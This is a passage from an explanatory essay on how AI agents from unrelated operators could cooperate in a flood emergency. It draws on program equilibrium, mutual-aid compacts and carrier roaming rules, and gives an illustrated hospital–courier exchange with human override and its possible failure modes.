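Software can also base its choice on the other side's code, a mechanism that isn't available to people. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The other player does best by submitting the same program and getting 2 points, since any other program meets a defector and gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a result a program equilibrium. The other side can check a program's text, whereas agents may take similarity scores on trust.

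The rule is brittle, because a single extra space in one program makes both defect. Later researchers found more flexible versions. In one by Caspar Oesterheld, a program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 10%. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on until one of them cooperates outright, after ten steps on average. That answer passes back up the chain, so both cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation from this program only 10% of the time.

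Tewolde and colleagues leave this mechanism for future research. It doesn't transfer easily to language models, because nobody can predict a model's choices by reading its billions of weights. But operators often surround a model with ordinary software that controls what it may do. The hospital could publish the short program that decides when to release oxygen, and the courier could publish one that allows a flight only if the hospital's program is the agreed version. Each would still need evidence that the other was running the program it had published, such as a signed statement from secure hardware.

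### The mechanisms in an emergency

Agents that meet in a flood may never meet in another emergency. With the payoffs above, cooperation requires a one-half chance of meeting again, so a one-in-ten chance is far too low. But their operators are likely to outlast the flood, and ordinary dealings between them can provide the needed repetition. A courier that refuses to fly for a hospital during a flood may want the hospital's business the next month. This doesn't help with a drone from another county whose operator never works in the city.

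Reputation records may sit on a server that no one can reach. Agents could instead carry signed receipts, such as a hospital's confirmation that a courier delivered insulin in March. Any agent with the hospital's public key could verify that receipt offline. However, an agent can leave out evidence of its failures, so its receipts show that it has sometimes helped but not how often it refused.

A mediator has to know which agents have delegated to it. On an unreliable network, one agent's message may arrive while the other's is lost. As in the two generals problem, whoever sends the last message can't be sure it arrived. The agents would do better to delegate before the flood by installing the same decision program.

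Contracts did best in *CoopEval*, but the agents there knew the payoffs, could agree in a few messages and could rely on the simulation to enforce payment. On the night of the flood, the supply agent may have no authority to commit the hospital's money, and nobody can enforce a promise before morning. Operators can solve both problems by signing the contract beforehand.

Any one of the five couriers could fly to the water company at a cost of £1,000 and save each of them £10,000. If they have agreed to split the cost equally, the one that flies receives £200 from each of the others. Each courier then gains £9,800 whoever flies, so none benefits from waiting for another to go. In the volunteer's dilemma without an agreement, each could expect only £9,000. The agreement should pay only for the flight that a common rule selects, because five simultaneous flights would cost each courier the full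 £1,000.

### Mutual aid agreed in advance

American states have had an agreement of this kind since 1996, when Congress approved the Emergency Management Assistance Compact. All fifty states belong to it. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, states used it to send about 66,000 people, most of them from the National Guard.

Under the compact, a state may decline to help, and it may keep whatever it needs to protect its own residents. The compact settles the questions that would otherwise delay help, and each of its answers has a possible counterpart in the flood.

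| Question | Under the compact | Possible rule for the hospital and courier |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The state that receives help reimburses the helper, which may waive the cost | The hospital pays a fixed price per flight |
| Who is liable? | Helpers are not liable for acts in good faith, except for gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct | The hospital covers accidental damage on flights it requested |
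| Who is in command? | Teams keep their own leaders, but the receiving state directs their work | The courier sets safety limits, and the hospital sets the destination |
| How does a request start? | By word of mouth if necessary, with written confirmation within 30 days | By a short signed message, with the paperwork later |

The last row may be the most useful for agents. The compact lets a state act on a phone call because both sides have already agreed on the consequences.

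Mobile phone companies, unlike states, compete for customers. In 2016 the large American carriers voluntarily committed to help one another in disasters, and in 2022 their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, made this a duty. When a disaster knocks out one carrier's network, others must carry its customers' calls where technically feasible. Carriers must also arrange mutual aid and test their roaming beforehand. When a rule binds every competitor, no company has to worry that helping will put it at a disadvantage.

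Advance agreements work mainly by reducing the number of unrelated operators, since two operators that have signed an agreement covering floods are no longer unrelated in a flood. To cover operators that have never dealt with each other, a city or industry could set up an open scheme that any operator can join once, as states join the compact, instead of signing a separate contract with every possible partner. An operator that hasn't joined would still be unrelated to the others.

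### An illustrated exchange

Suppose the hospital, the three couriers, the tower and the provider of the household assistant have joined such a scheme. They have exchanged public keys and agent cards, fixed a price per flight, and tested their agents in a drill. The hospital has given its supply agent the standing permission described earlier: at most five cylinders while the mains power is off, and no more than one to each address in the hospital's patient records. The exchange below is an untested illustration.

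| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 01:40 | Signed alert | The household assistant reports a power cut and a patient at 9 Mill Lane whose battery ends at 04:00. The message is marked as real, states what the assistant observed itself, and expires at 04:00. |
| 01:45 | Corroboration | The supply agent finds the address in the patient records, sees from its own meter that the power is off, and receives a separate report of flooding from the tower. |
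| 01:55 | Limited offer | It reserves one cylinder for that address only. A drone must collect it by 03:30. |
| 02:00 | Allocation | It announces the delivery, the couriers bid, and courier A wins. |
| 02:10 | Log | Each agent stores the messages it received, its decision and the reason. The tower keeps a second copy. |
| 03:30 | Expiry | If no drone has collected the cylinder, the reservation ends and the cylinder returns to stock. |
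| Any time | Human takeover | The night nurse can stop or change any step. Cases outside the rules go to her, and the operators take back control when the network returns. |

Most of these parts come from older systems. The alert's fields resemble CAP's, the allocation follows the contract net, and the cost and liability terms resemble the states' compact. A2A could carry the messages, with an extension to define the extra fields. If everything works, the drone delivers the cylinder at 02:50.

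Suppose that five other household assistants run on the same model, which treats any long power cut as an emergency for a patient with an oxygen machine. Each sends an alert at about 01:00. All five patients have a full spare cylinder at home, but their assistants have no record of it. The signatures are valid, the addresses are in the records and the power is off, so the supply agent releases the five cylinders it may release. When the alert from Mill Lane arrives at 01:40, it has no more that it may release.

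Nobody lied, and the checks correctly confirmed who the patients were and that their power was off, but not whether they were about to run out of oxygen. The supply agent could require each alert to list the patient's remaining supplies, and wait until the latest safe time before choosing the most urgent cases. That would help only if the assistants knew about the spare cylinders, and they might have to wake the patients to ask.

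The exchange can also fail after the supply agent has made the right choice. Suppose courier A's drone collects the cylinder at 02:30, meets a strong headwind and lands on the tower roof with an empty battery. Its message about the landing never arrives. At 02:50 the supply agent notices the delivery report is missing, but it has already released the one cylinder it may send to Mill Lane. That cylinder is a few streets away, where the building agent can see it but has no permission to give it to another courier's drone.

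The limit that protects the hospital from repeated false requests has blocked a second attempt at a genuine delivery. The nurse could approve another cylinder if the supply agent reached her by 03:30, but she may be busy with a patient. The hospital could instead allow a second cylinder whenever a report is overdue. But if every delivery might need two, the hospital could count on its five cylinders to cover only two patients.
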